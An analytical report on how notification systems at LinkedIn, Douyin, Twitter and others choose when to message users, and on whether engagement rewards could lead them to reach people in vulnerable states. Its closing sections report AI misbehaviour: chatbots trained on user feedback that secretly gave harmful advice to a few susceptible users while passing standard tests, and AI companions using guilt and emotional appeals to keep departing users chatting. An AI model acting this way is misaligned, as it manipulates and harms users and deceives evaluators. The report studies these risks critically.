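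Without a message, people sought about as much support after stating a need (2.82) as after passing the fixed cutoff (2.78). This is some evidence against the idea that people who stated a need were going to call a friend anyway, though it is based on few observations.

The rules also changed how many messages the app sent: 46 under stated need, 110 under the personal threshold and 221 under the fixed cutoff. If the rates above held for all messages, people followed the advice about 20, 24 and 51 times, respectively. Stated need had the highest rate per message, but the fixed cutoff led to more than twice as many attempts to get support, and to many more ignored messages.

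### Acting sooner or acting at all

A well-timed message can get a person to do something sooner than they would have anyway, or to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. As with the Drink Less reminders, researchers can tell which happened only if they check again later.

*Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) compares sending times using the logs of a WhatsApp chatbot for mothers in Nigeria. Some broadcasts went out in batches over a day, so different mothers received the same broadcast at different hours. Afternoon and evening messages did no better or worse than morning ones. Mothers were 23 percentage points less likely to read a message within six hours if it was sent after 10 pm, but they eventually read these late messages about as often. Presumably, most of the late messages arrived while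 mothers were asleep.

This evidence is weaker than a trial's because nobody randomized the hours, the order within each batch is unknown, and 193 of the 266 late-night messages came from a single broadcast.

The same logs contain a much larger difference that has nothing to do with the mothers' state. WhatsApp lets an organisation send freely written messages only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, it delivers only templates approved in advance. None of the 35,500 freely written messages sent within that window failed, but 98.6% of those known to have been sent after it failed. These later messages included an offer to speak with a medical professional, which almost never arrived. Timing determined whether a mother could act on a message at all, but it did so through a delivery rule rather than by influencing her.

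*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app. The experiment compared the app's usual scheduled campaigns with software that learned how to message each user. Users assigned to the software also acted sooner, filing earlier especially between three weeks and one week before the deadline, but the two groups had converged by the deadline.

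Even the earlier filing may not be an effect of timing. Besides choosing when to contact people, the software chose between email, push notifications and in-app messages, and varied the tone, the incentive and what the message asked people to do. Jeunen and Wheeler, who work for Aampe, the company that makes the software, say that message frequency was stable, but they also credit the software with getting more engagement from fewer messages. Any of these changes could explain why users were 21% less likely to unsubscribe after its messages than after the usual ones.

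Ally+ gave a different result when measured the same way. The fixed model raised replies within ten minutes by 38% and replies at any time by 12%. These percentages have different bases, because far more people reply eventually than within ten minutes, so the gap between them doesn't show that most of the gain was just faster replies.

| Comparison | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Ally+, fixed model against random time | 10.8 points more replies within 10 minutes | 8.0 points more replies at any time |
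| WhatsApp, after 10 pm against morning | 23 points fewer read within 6 hours | No clear difference |
| Tax app, learning software against usual campaigns | More people filed in the weeks before the deadline | No lasting difference by the deadline |

About three-quarters of the percentage-point gain in Ally+ remained when the researchers counted replies at any time, though the leftover greetings probably inflate both figures. A likely reason for the contrast is that a tax return has to be filed eventually and an unread message stays on the phone, whereas few people go back to answer "Good morning" the next day. Timing should have the most lasting influence on actions people take either now or not at all, and impulse purchases are closer to this than filing a tax return is.

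### The claim that timing matters as much as content

Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *You Are in Control of Your State* that the same message can have a large effect when a person's state is shifting and almost none at other times, so that "timing carries as much of the variance as content". They later go further and say that timing has more influence than content.

The quoted sentence is based on a figure that shows a person's state rising and falling over 24 hours, with a window in which a message would work best. In the caption, Biswas and colleagues describe the figure as schematic and not drawn from their data. A second figure, in which well-timed messages have several times the effect of badly timed ones, is also illustrative. Biswas and colleagues have a platform with more than 200,000 users, but they report only general patterns from it and no effect sizes. Two of them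 co-founded the company that runs the platform, and they mention patent applications covering its methods for choosing what to send and when.

They also say that a message can have at least ten times as much effect at a good moment as at a bad one. None of the trials above found a difference close to that, but comparing with random times understates the gap between the best and worst moments, as in the invented shopping example.

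Biswas and colleagues propose a suitable test, randomizing the timing and content of each message independently, but they don't report having run one. With two wordings and two ways of choosing the moment, there would be four combinations. Researchers could average over the wordings to get the effect of timing, and over the ways of choosing the moment to get the effect of content.

Even then, the answer would depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Testing two similar reminders, each sent at noon or 3 am, would make timing look far more important than content. Testing a plain reminder against a cash offer, each sent at noon or 1 pm, would do the opposite.

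## LinkedIn's experiment with delivery time

LinkedIn ran an experiment on the queue described earlier, which holds less urgent notifications that have already passed a quality filter. The experiment changed only how long the company held them back. Few published experiments on a large platform separate when to send from whether to send so clearly. The test is fairly old, since the paper describing it, *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, first appeared at a conference in February 2019, though it went online in 2022.

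### Holding back a badge

The test used badge notifications, which raise the number shown on an app's icon. Members can't see what the notification is about until they open the app, so its wording can't influence whether they open it. LinkedIn uses badges for news that can wait, such as a colleague's birthday or work anniversary, while an invitation to connect appears on the phone's screen straight away.

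How long a notification can wait in the queue depends on what it is about. A birthday reminder, for instance, can go out on the day itself or several days before. Every four hours, the system decides whether to send something from the queue or wait, so a notification that stays valid for two days has about 12 decision points. The interval between decisions is fixed, whereas Douyin's system also chooses when to make its next decision.

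### Predicting a visit with and without a notification

If a member is about to open the app anyway, a badge gains LinkedIn nothing. The system therefore predicts how likely the member is to visit in the next T hours if it sends a notification, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference is a predicted sending effect:

gain = P(visit within T hours if sent) − P(visit within T hours if not sent, after W hours away)

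W is the number of hours since the member's last visit or last notification, whichever came later.

Both probabilities come from a curve F(t), the chance that a member visits within t hours of the start of a wait. Sending a notification starts a new wait, so the first probability is simply F(T), using the curve for a member who has just received one. The second has to take account of the W hours that have already passed without a visit:

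P(visit if not sent) = [F(W + T) − F(W)] / [1 − F(W)]

Suppose 40% of members visit within 24 hours and 43% within 28 hours. Of every 100 members, 60 are still away after 24 hours and 3 of those visit in the next four, so the chance is 3 / 60, or 5%.

For the shape of the curve, the researchers chose the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians often use for the time until a machine fails or a patient falls ill:

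F(t) = 1 − e^(−λtᵏ)

The rate λ sets how soon a member tends to visit. It depends on factors such as the member's recent visits, the number on the badge and the notifications received in the past week. Sending a notification raises the badge number by one, which changes λ. Most members respond more to an increase when the number is low than when it is high.

The shape k determines whether the chance of a visit changes with time away. If k is 1, someone who has been away for a day is just as likely to visit in the next hour as someone who left a minute ago. If k is below 1, the chance falls the longer the person stays away. The researchers expected k to be close to 1. They found that it was below 1 but don't report the figure.

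### Waits that another notification cuts short

The model learned from a week of ordinary notifications sent to hundreds of millions of members, and from those members' visits. Many of the waits between a notification and a visit have no clear end in these data, because another notification arrived first. Say a member gets a badge at 9 am and another at 1 pm, then opens the app at 2 pm. The wait after the second badge lasted an hour. The wait after the first lasted at least four hours, but nobody can know when she would have visited if the second badge hadn't arrived.

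Statisticians call the first wait censored. Leaving such waits out would make members seem quicker to visit than they are, because long waits are the most likely to be cut short. Crediting the 2 pm visit to both badges would count it twice. The model avoids both errors by using only what the data show about each wait:

likelihood = product of f(t) over completed waits × product of [1 − F(t)] over censored waits

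Here f(t) is the probability density of a wait of exactly t hours, and 1 − F(t) is the probability of a wait longer than t. The researchers then find the values of k and the other parameters that maximize this product. The method still assumes that, among members with the same recorded features, those who got another notification were as likely to visit soon as those who didn't.

The researchers compared the model with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, using the same information about members. For visits within 24 hours of a notification, the new model ranked a randomly chosen visitor above a randomly chosen non-visitor 85% of the time, compared with 73% for logistic regression. This measures how well the model predicts who will visit after a notification, but not how well it predicts the difference the notification makes, which is the prediction the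 system needs.

### Why the gain grows with time away

For example, a hypothetical member has a shape of 0.5, and a rate of 0.10 without a new notification and 0.15 with one. The system looks four hours ahead.

| Hours away (W) | Chance of a visit if sent | Chance if not sent | Gain | Gain / chance if not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 11.6% | 14.3 points | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 7.4% | 18.6 points | 2.5 |
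| 9 | 25.9% | 5.9% | 20.0 points | 3.4 |
| 24 | 25.9% | 3.8% | 22.1 points | 5.7 |

The chance after sending is 1 − e^(−0.15 × √4), or 25.9%, however long the member has been away. The chance without sending is 1 − e^(−0.10 × (√(W+4) − √W)). The difference in square roots shrinks from 1.24 at one hour to 0.39 at 24 hours, so the unprompted chance falls and the gain from sending grows. This happens for any shape below 1, but more slowly the closer the shape is to 1. With a shape of 0.9 and the same rates, the unprompted chance falls only from 27.8% to 22.9%.

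In this model, the member is no more receptive after a day than after an hour. The chance of a visit after a notification is 25.9% at both times, but the notification adds about 8 percentage points more at hour 24 than at hour 1 because the member is less likely to visit without it. LinkedIn's system gains by reaching people who would otherwise stay away, whereas Ally+ looked for moments when people were likely to answer. If LinkedIn counted only visits after notifications, it would calculate a timing leverage of 1 and might conclude that timing made no difference.

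Much of the predicted gain depends on the assumption that a notification restarts the wait. Even if the rate stayed at 0.10 after sending, the model would predict a gain of about 14 points at hour 24, because it would still restart the member's wait. The assumption is plausible if people notice a new badge and then gradually forget it.

But the chance of a visit can also appear to fall because frequent visitors return sooner, leaving mostly infrequent visitors among those still away. Suppose half of members have a 50% chance of visiting in any four-hour period, and the other half have a 4% chance. On average, 27% visit in the first four hours. After 24 hours, nearly everyone still away is an infrequent visitor, and only about 5% visit in the next four. Nobody's habits have changed, but a model that didn't distinguish the two groups would predict that a notification could bring the figure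 back up to 27%. LinkedIn's model uses each member's recent visits, which should remove much of this error but probably not all of it, so only an experiment could show whether the timing worked.

### The rule LinkedIn used

The most obvious rule would be to send a notification whenever the gain exceeds some threshold. The researchers found that another rule sometimes worked better, and used it in the experiment:

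send if gain / P(visit if not sent) > threshold

With a threshold of 3, the system would hold back the invented member's notification at one and five hours and send it at nine.

Dividing by the unprompted chance also changes who gets notifications. If a notification raises a frequent visitor's chance from 50% to 65%, the gain is 15 points and the ratio is 0.3. If it raises an infrequent visitor's chance from 2% to 8%, the gain is 6 points and the ratio is 3. The rule favours the infrequent visitor, even though that notification would produce fewer extra visits on average. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) explains the division as a way to adjust for how active each member is. Without it, a single threshold could mean frequent interruptions for people who already visit often.

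The rule does not account for why someone is away. A member who is on holiday, or has decided to spend less time on LinkedIn, may score higher each day they stay away.

### What the one-week test found

The experiment ran for a week. One group of members got notifications according to the rule, and a control group got them as soon as they were available. A third group got them under a much simpler rule, which sent a notification only if the badge number was 0 or 1.

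| Outcome | Model against immediate sending | Model against simple badge rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | +1.86% | +0.67% |
| Sessions with activity in the news feed | +1.78% | +0.69% |
| Sessions that included the notifications page | +6.19% | +1.51% |
| Click rate on notifications | +2.51% | +4.48% |

A session is a visit to the site or app that ends after 15 minutes without activity. All the differences were statistically significant, but *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* doesn't give their margins of error or the number of people in each group.

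Together, the two columns imply that the simple rule raised sessions by about 1.2% over immediate sending. The rule therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the model's gain without predicting anything, just by not adding to a badge that already showed 2 or more. But its click rate was about 2% lower than with immediate sending.

Immediate sending is also a fairly weak comparison. If several birthdays and anniversaries come up at once, the control group gets all the notifications together, so some of the gain may come from spreading them out. *TIM* (2024) reports a stricter comparison on a video platform, where the control group's notifications were spread evenly over time and the same method decided how many each user got in both groups. Choosing the times with a model raised the click rate by 1% and daily active users by 0.1%. Watch time rose by 0.066%, which could be chance. These outcomes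 differ from LinkedIn's, but they suggest that personal timing adds fairly little once notifications are well spaced.

LinkedIn's table doesn't include the number of notifications sent. Yuan and colleagues say that when a queued notification is about to expire, a separate quality check determines whether the system sends or drops it. If the 2019 system did the same, holding notifications back would also have reduced their number. The control group got everything that passed the first filter, so extra notifications are unlikely to explain the increase in sessions. Fewer notifications might explain it, if immediate sending had been giving people so many that they stopped looking at them.

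The researchers describe the results as providing more value to users, but all four outcomes are visits or clicks. They argue that the extra sessions were about as good as the existing ones because sessions with feed activity, in which a member interacts with a post or views at least ten, rose by nearly the same percentage as sessions overall. This is reasonable evidence that people didn't just open the app and leave, but little evidence of whether they were glad they came. The table also doesn't report how many people turned notifications off.

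### From spacing to control of all notifications

The 2019 rule accounted only for the next four hours. A badge that brings someone back this afternoon might make them less likely to respond tomorrow, and the only way to balance these effects was to adjust the rule's threshold. Engineers had to do this by trial and error on real users, which typically took one to three weeks.

Yuan and colleagues replaced the rule with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. The reward was a visit before the next decision point. For each action, sending or waiting, the software estimated the total of future visits, giving less weight to later ones:

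value of an action = expected visits in the next period + γ × visits in the period after + γ² × visits in the one after that + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At each decision point, the system takes the action with the higher value.

To get training data, LinkedIn had its existing system occasionally choose at random whether to send or wait, for a small percentage of users over one week. The system recorded each decision, including decisions not to send, along with the data it had about the user at the time. LinkedIn was already keeping something close to a delivery log, though for its own engineers rather than auditors.

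Software trained on such records often does no better than the system that produced them. In a simulation of the queue, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 versions of the software, and only 38 did better. They used a statistical check to pick a promising version before trying it on real users.

In a one-week test against the 2019 rule, the chosen version raised sessions by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. The click rate rose by 4.53%, and people unfollowed notification sources 4.37% less often. Yuan and colleagues attribute the last two changes mainly to sending fewer notifications. The figures support this for unfollowing, since unfollows per notification fell by only about 1%. The increase in sessions is harder to explain by fewer notifications alone, but the test can't separate the effect of better timing from that of less clutter. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a week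 is too short to show long-term effects.

Later systems no longer isolate the effect of timing. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to urgent notifications, which the system drops if it doesn't send them at once, and added a penalty for each notification sent. Despite the penalty, one version sent 7.72% more notifications, with no significant change in sessions and 0.69% fewer weekly users. A more cautious version did better, and LinkedIn introduced it for all users.

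*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) is the newest published test. It used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The model uses a short history of a member's notifications and visits to predict a fairly good future outcome for that member, then chooses the action that tended to precede such outcomes in past data. It can send a badge, send a push notification or do nothing. Its gains may therefore come from choosing a more noticeable kind of notification, or from having far more information about members than the system it replaced.

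| System | Compared with | Sessions | Notifications sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-time model, 2019 | Immediate sending | +1.86% | Not reported | +2.51% |
| Reinforcement learning for the queue, 2022 | Waiting-time model | +0.30% | −3.49% | +4.53% |
| Reinforcement learning for all notifications, 2022 | System based on separate predictions | +0.24% | −1.73% | +2.26% |
| Transformer, 2025 | Earlier reinforcement learning | +0.72% | −1.68% | No significant change |

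The gains can't be added together, because the tests covered different notifications and the later ones ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity instead of 15. But in all three later tests, LinkedIn got more visits with fewer notifications. An auditor who measured pressure on users by counting messages would have concluded that the pressure fell.

### A small percentage of a very large number

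LinkedIn's researchers consider gains of this size important. Prabhakar and colleagues call increases of 0.24% in sessions and 0.18% in weekly users a significant business impact, partly because the percentages are of all activity on the site, including visits unrelated to notifications. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025), which covers choosing content rather than timing, also describes its gains as modest in percentage terms but significant at LinkedIn's scale.

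That scale is hard to estimate. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, told investors in April 2026 that the site had 1.3 billion members, but many of them may rarely visit. Social Media Today reports 56.5 million active users in the EU in the first half of 2026, and says this is the only figure LinkedIn gives for active users. Notifications probably prompt much of what these people do on the site, since LinkedIn says in a job advertisement that its notification systems drive more than half of all engagement.

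Suppose each of the 56.5 million EU users visits five times a week, and better timing raises that by 1.86%, as it did in the 2019 test. LinkedIn would gain about 5.3 million visits a week, an average of one extra visit per person every 11 weeks. If each extra visit lasts five minutes and doesn't replace another, that comes to about 24 minutes a year per person and more than 20 million hours a year for the whole group.

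An average increase of 1.86% in visits could mean a small change for every user or a large change for a few. Spread evenly, it adds 24 minutes a year on the site, which is trivial for most people, and some of the extra visits will be welcome. If the timing affected only one user in twenty, and those users otherwise visited as often as everyone else, each would go from five visits a week to almost seven. The 2019 rule favoured people who were unlikely to visit on their own, so its effects may well have been uneven, but the published results don't break them down by type of user.

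A member could not realistically notice the average effect. Even if her visits varied only as much as chance alone would produce, she would need more than 170 years of records under each timing policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.86% difference. Outside researchers could compare many people instead, but a one-week test would require roughly 90,000 people in each group if weekly visits had a standard deviation of 7 across users. LinkedIn can easily run a test that large. Ocejo and colleagues ran each of their tests on 2% of users, which in the EU alone would be more than a million people.

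## Douyin's system that schedules its own notifications

LinkedIn's system checks its queue every few hours, while Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China, now uses software that also picks when it will next consider sending each user a notification. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the software STEPS and reports that it is in full use on the app, which has more than a billion users.

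Douyin's earlier system planned each person's notifications before the day began, so it couldn't respond to what they did that day. Checking whether to notify each person at short, fixed intervals would solve that problem but take a lot of computing, while checking less often would miss good moments. The newer system, STEPS, instead schedules its own times to decide whether to send a notification, separately for each user.

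### Twitter's model of future opens

STEPS tries to maximize visits over the rest of the day, not just the response to the next notification. A system that counts only the immediate response will always send, because people can't open a notification they never get. Twitter had taken a step toward optimizing for later behavior a few years earlier, with a model that also counts later opens (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Should I send this notification?*).

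The model used a person's streak, meaning how many notifications in a row they had opened or ignored. In Twitter's records, people on a run of opens were more likely than usual to open the next notification, and people on a run of ignored ones were less likely. If p is the chance that someone opens the current notification, then:

value of sending = p × (1 + later opens after an open) + (1 − p) × later opens after an ignored notification

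Suppose Twitter expects 5.2 later opens if the person opens this notification, 4.9 if they ignore it and 5.0 if it sends nothing. Counting the immediate open as well, sending is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the person opens the notification, is above about 8%.

Streaks may not cause these differences. Someone who opens notifications only at weekends will have long runs of both kinds, whatever Twitter does. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the pattern was causal because the earlier system hadn't varied its decisions at random, so they tested several guesses.

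In a 33-day experiment, the best version treated a fifth of the pattern as causal. Compared with Twitter's existing rule, it sent 5.79% fewer notifications and raised the open rate by 7.96% and daily users by 0.20%. Sending everything up to the same daily limit raised daily users more, by 0.50%, but took 24.95% more notifications.

The model decided whether to send a notification, and affected timing only by holding notifications back. It didn't use the time of day, which O'Brien and colleagues list as a possible addition.

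### How STEPS chooses a moment

STEPS works in a loop. A planning component picks a waiting time, say 90 minutes. When the time is up, a small model that uses little compute filters out requests that are unlikely to be worthwhile. An execution component then uses the user's recent activity and the available videos to decide whether to send a notification. After that, the planning component picks the next waiting time. Some events, such as a live broadcast by someone the user follows, can trigger a decision before the wait is over.

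The planning and execution components both work from a *target return*, a number for how well the rest of the day should go:

return = visit − λ × notifications switched off

A visit counts as 1, and further visits that day add nothing. The weight λ sets how much the score drops if the user switches off notifications. If switching off also counts as 1 and λ is 0.5, a day with a visit scores 1, or 0.5 if the user then switches off notifications.

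The planning component learned from more than six months of Douyin's records which waits tended to come before which returns for users in similar circumstances. When STEPS runs, this component receives a target and produces a wait that fits it. In a standard version of the model, the target had little effect because it was one noisy number among many details about the user. The researchers fixed this by multiplying those details by values calculated from the target. A target of 0 then produced waits about 1.8 times as long as a target of 1, close to the pattern in the records.

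Waits can last up to 24 hours, and a 30-minute error matters more in a short wait than in a long one. The researchers therefore divided the waits in the records into 100 ranges with equal numbers of cases. Short waits are common, so the ranges are narrow there and wide for long waits. For each boundary between ranges, the model estimates the probability that the wait should be longer. It then adds up the ranges, weighted by those probabilities:

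wait = sum of (width of range × probability that the wait should exceed its upper boundary)

A simplified version might have boundaries at 10, 30, 60 and 180 minutes and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each interval's length by its probability gives a wait of 9 + 16 + 15 + 12 = 52 minutes.

This method averages the possible waits, so if the records equally support 20 minutes and six hours, the model will choose about three hours, which may suit nobody. The planning component is therefore not very good at targeting narrow windows, though the execution component can still reject a bad moment.

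During training, the researchers varied λ at random between 0 and 1 and gave the model its value each time. Operators can therefore change λ while the system is running, without retraining it, and get more visits but also more people switching off notifications, or fewer of both. Because one trained model can follow many timing policies, an auditor would need to know the model's settings as well as the model itself.

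### What the live test found

ByteDance randomly assigned devices to different systems for 14 days. With STEPS, people used the app on 0.2843% more days than with the earlier system, and 1.9089% fewer people switched off notifications. STEPS also cut computing by 79.42%, mainly because its filter drops about three-quarters of requests before the system ranks any videos. Zhang and colleagues don't give margins of error.

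For someone who uses Douyin 20 days a month, a 0.2843% increase means one extra day about every year and a half. If a billion people used it that often, the same increase would add about 57 million days of use a month.

| Component | Days of use | People switching off notifications | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +0.1808% | −0.9781% | −4.54% |
| Execution | +0.1035% | −0.6843% | Not reported |
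| Filter | Not reported | −0.2465% | −74.88% |
| All of STEPS | +0.2843% | −1.9089% | −79.42% |

The figures for the components add up to the totals to the last decimal place. Results from separate experiments would almost never do that. The paper probably lists what each component added to the ones before it, or calculates the totals by adding up separate results.

Planning accounts for 64% of the gain in days of use. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to planned requests being more likely to get through the other two components, so it isn't a pure timing effect. The share of requests that passed the filter rose by 12.3%, and the share of those that the execution component approved rose by 2.3%. The share of requests that ended in a notification therefore rose by about 15%. The paper doesn't report whether the total number of notifications changed.

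The drop in people switching off notifications may be due more to timing. With the planning component, gaps of under 20 minutes between notifications became 36% less common, and the median gap grew by about a quarter. But longer gaps can also mean fewer notifications per person, and this experiment, unlike the TIM experiment, didn't set the number of notifications the same way for both groups.

### Why Kuaishou's similar result doesn't settle the matter

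Kuaishou, a rival short-video app, got almost the same gain by choosing content. *HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks which videos and creators to feature in notifications. The system raised daily users by 0.181% and the click rate by 1.577%.

The 0.181% is close to the 0.1808% from Douyin's planning component, but the two figures don't show that timing and content matter equally. They measure fairly similar things, since adding up daily users over a test gives the total days of use. But each company compared its new system with its own old one, and a weak old system makes any replacement look good. The apps also have different users, and Douyin's figure reflects both timing and how many requests get through.

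*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* warns that companies often credit gains to the wrong part of a notification system. It recommends separate tests of what to feature, when to send it and how to word it. Neither company has published a test that varies both content and timing.

### How a system could come to favour vulnerable states

Suppose a notification raises the chance of a visit by 5 percentage points on an ordinary night, and by 15 on a night when the user is lonely and can't sleep. A system that gets credit for visits will score higher if it sends more notifications on the lonely nights. This can happen without anyone deciding to exploit loneliness. The system doesn't need a measure of loneliness either, as long as something in its data tends to be different on those nights.

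To learn to send notifications when people are vulnerable, the system needs inputs that vary with a person's state, and its reward must count a visit in a vulnerable state as much as any other. People must also respond more to notifications in that state. The system's past data must include some notifications sent at such times, or it will have no examples to learn from.

STEPS clearly has a suitable reward, since a visit counts as 1 whatever the reason for it. Visit length wouldn't be a much better measure. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), which draws on interviews with social media users, points out that watch time can't distinguish genuine interest from compulsive viewing.

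The inputs are probably good enough too. STEPS uses the current time, the time of the last notification and data about the user. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in two short-video datasets. They found that the more someone had already watched in a session, the more further viewing appealed to them, for an average of about five to seven minutes before fatigue set in. They found almost no such pattern in shopping data.

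Xu and colleagues call this addiction, but it could be ordinary absorption. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) defines addiction by the harm it does rather than the amount of use, and says that no formal study had yet tested whether platform records can identify it. A timing policy can still work without identifying addiction, as long as it predicts who will respond.

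It is unknown whether people respond more to Douyin's notifications when they are in a vulnerable state. The closest evidence in the STEPS paper concerns heavy users who hadn't opened the app that day. The execution component became more likely to send them notifications as the day went on, with a peak in the evening, but less likely to send them to light users who had also stayed away.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the system works well, because a notification can still bring a heavy user back that day. Many of these people were probably just busy, but the reward, like LinkedIn's rule, makes no exception for people who are staying away on purpose.

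### What related systems have learned

Researchers studying recommenders have mostly asked whether a system might learn to change its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a system that recommended 30 political articles to each user and got credit for clicks. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. The system learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles that they rarely clicked, and then to get more clicks by showing them left-wing ones. It did much the same to right-wing users.

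The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result shows only that a system can discover and use such an effect if one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish an effect a system could learn to use from one it has learned to use. To test for the latter, they ask whether the system would have learned to act differently in a world where its recommendations didn't change people.

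A system that waits for vulnerable moments could pass that test. It doesn't have to make anyone lonely, so it would learn the same timing even if notifications had no effect on people's later moods. Choosing moments is also easier than changing moods, because the system doesn't need to give up clicks now to get more later.

Experiments with language models suggest that training can produce selective targeting by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained chatbots to get positive feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom would reward harmful advice, such as encouragement to use drugs. The chatbots learned to recognize these users from details about their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for toxic language and excessive agreement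 found no difference between the trained chatbots and the original model.

That experiment used simulated people and was about what the chatbot told them, not when it did so. But the same process could in principle pick out one night in fifty instead of one user in fifty, and an audit based on averages might miss it for the same reason.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a large experiment with real users of a Chinese short-video app, in which the recommender appears to have learned from late-night behaviour in a way nobody intended. In a 2022 campaign, the app boosted videos between 1 and 5 am in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Although each person got at most one boosted video, the group with the boost used the app 14.75% more during those hours in the week of the campaign, and 3.6% more in the eighth week after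 it.

Luo and colleagues think that people's responses trained the recommender to show them more celebrity videos and related content. But the changes in the feed were small. Gaming videos, the category that grew most, rose from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations. Such small changes may not explain all the extra night-time use.

Evidence from other deployed systems is thin. YouTube built a recommender on the premise that today's recommendations shape what users do tomorrow, and one change to it raised watch time by 0.85%. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the published results don't show that the gain came from changing users.

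### Does a penalty for switching off protect people?

When people switch off notifications, a company loses a way to reach them, so it has a reason to avoid annoying them. The STEPS results partly support this, since fewer people switched off notifications after the system spaced the messages better.

But someone who opens Douyin at midnight and watches for two hours may regret it the next morning without being annoyed by the notification. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people as having an impulsive side that keeps scrolling and a more considered side that decides whether to visit. In that model, higher engagement can leave people worse off. The considered side would decide whether to switch off notifications, and it may well keep them on if most are useful, for example if the person gets 30 a month and regrets opening only one.

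In the earlier example, a notification adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a visit on an ordinary night and 15 on a lonely one. If people are equally likely to switch off notifications on either kind of night, no penalty can make the ordinary night the better time to send. As the penalty grew, the system would stop sending on ordinary nights first and eventually stop altogether.

The penalty protects lonely users only if they are more likely to switch off notifications. Suppose 0.5% do so after a notification on a lonely night, compared with 0.1% on an ordinary one. The penalty then has to be more than 25 times the value of a visit before the ordinary night becomes the better choice. STEPS trained with λ only up to 1. If the paper counts visits and switching off on the same scale, as its formulas suggest, its penalty would be far too small to change the choice in this example.

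People also switch off notifications too rarely for a system to learn much from when they do. At Twitter, even sending 25% more notifications for 33 days did not change how many people had them on by a statistically significant amount.

Kuaishou's system uses more kinds of negative feedback. After someone opens a notification, a video they watch loses 5 points if they mark it as disliked and 10 if they report it. This should discourage misleading or unpleasant videos, but someone who watches a good video at a bad time has no reason to dislike or report it.

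### What a check would need

No one seems to have published a check of whether a deployed notification system tends to reach people when they are vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues tested how STEPS affected activity, annoyance and computing costs, but didn't test for this. Twitter couldn't have checked properly with the records it used in 2022, because they left out decisions not to send a notification. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they were considering logging those too.

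With STEPS, even a record of every decision point could mislead an auditor, because the system chooses when those points occur. Suppose it considers notifying a user ten times as often on bad nights as on good ones, and sends a notification at half of the decision points on both. The auditor would see the same 50% rate on both kinds of night, even though the user got ten times as many notifications on a bad night. The auditor would also need to know the user's state at times when STEPS had scheduled no decision.

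## AI assistants that choose when to speak

Notification systems such as Douyin's choose when to notify someone and which existing video or post to send. A conversational assistant writes its own messages, often in response to something the person has just said or done, so it is harder to tell whether its influence comes from when it speaks or what it says.

### When someone says goodbye

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Most of these apps earn money from ads, subscriptions or other purchases, so they benefit from longer chats. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companions do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. The app can tell from a goodbye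 that it is about to lose the user's attention, without the phone data that Ally+ needed.

The researchers tested six companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them read each reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a well-being app.

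The first five apps average 37%. The paper's abstract applies that figure to all 1,200 goodbyes, but the average is 31% when Flourish is included.

De Freitas and colleagues describe the appeals as strategically timed, but their test can't show this because they collected only replies to goodbyes. A character written as a needy partner might plead for attention throughout a chat. To find out whether apps make these appeals mainly at the end, someone would also have to count them in the middle of conversations.

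The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five appeals, chosen at random. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

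| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (described in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
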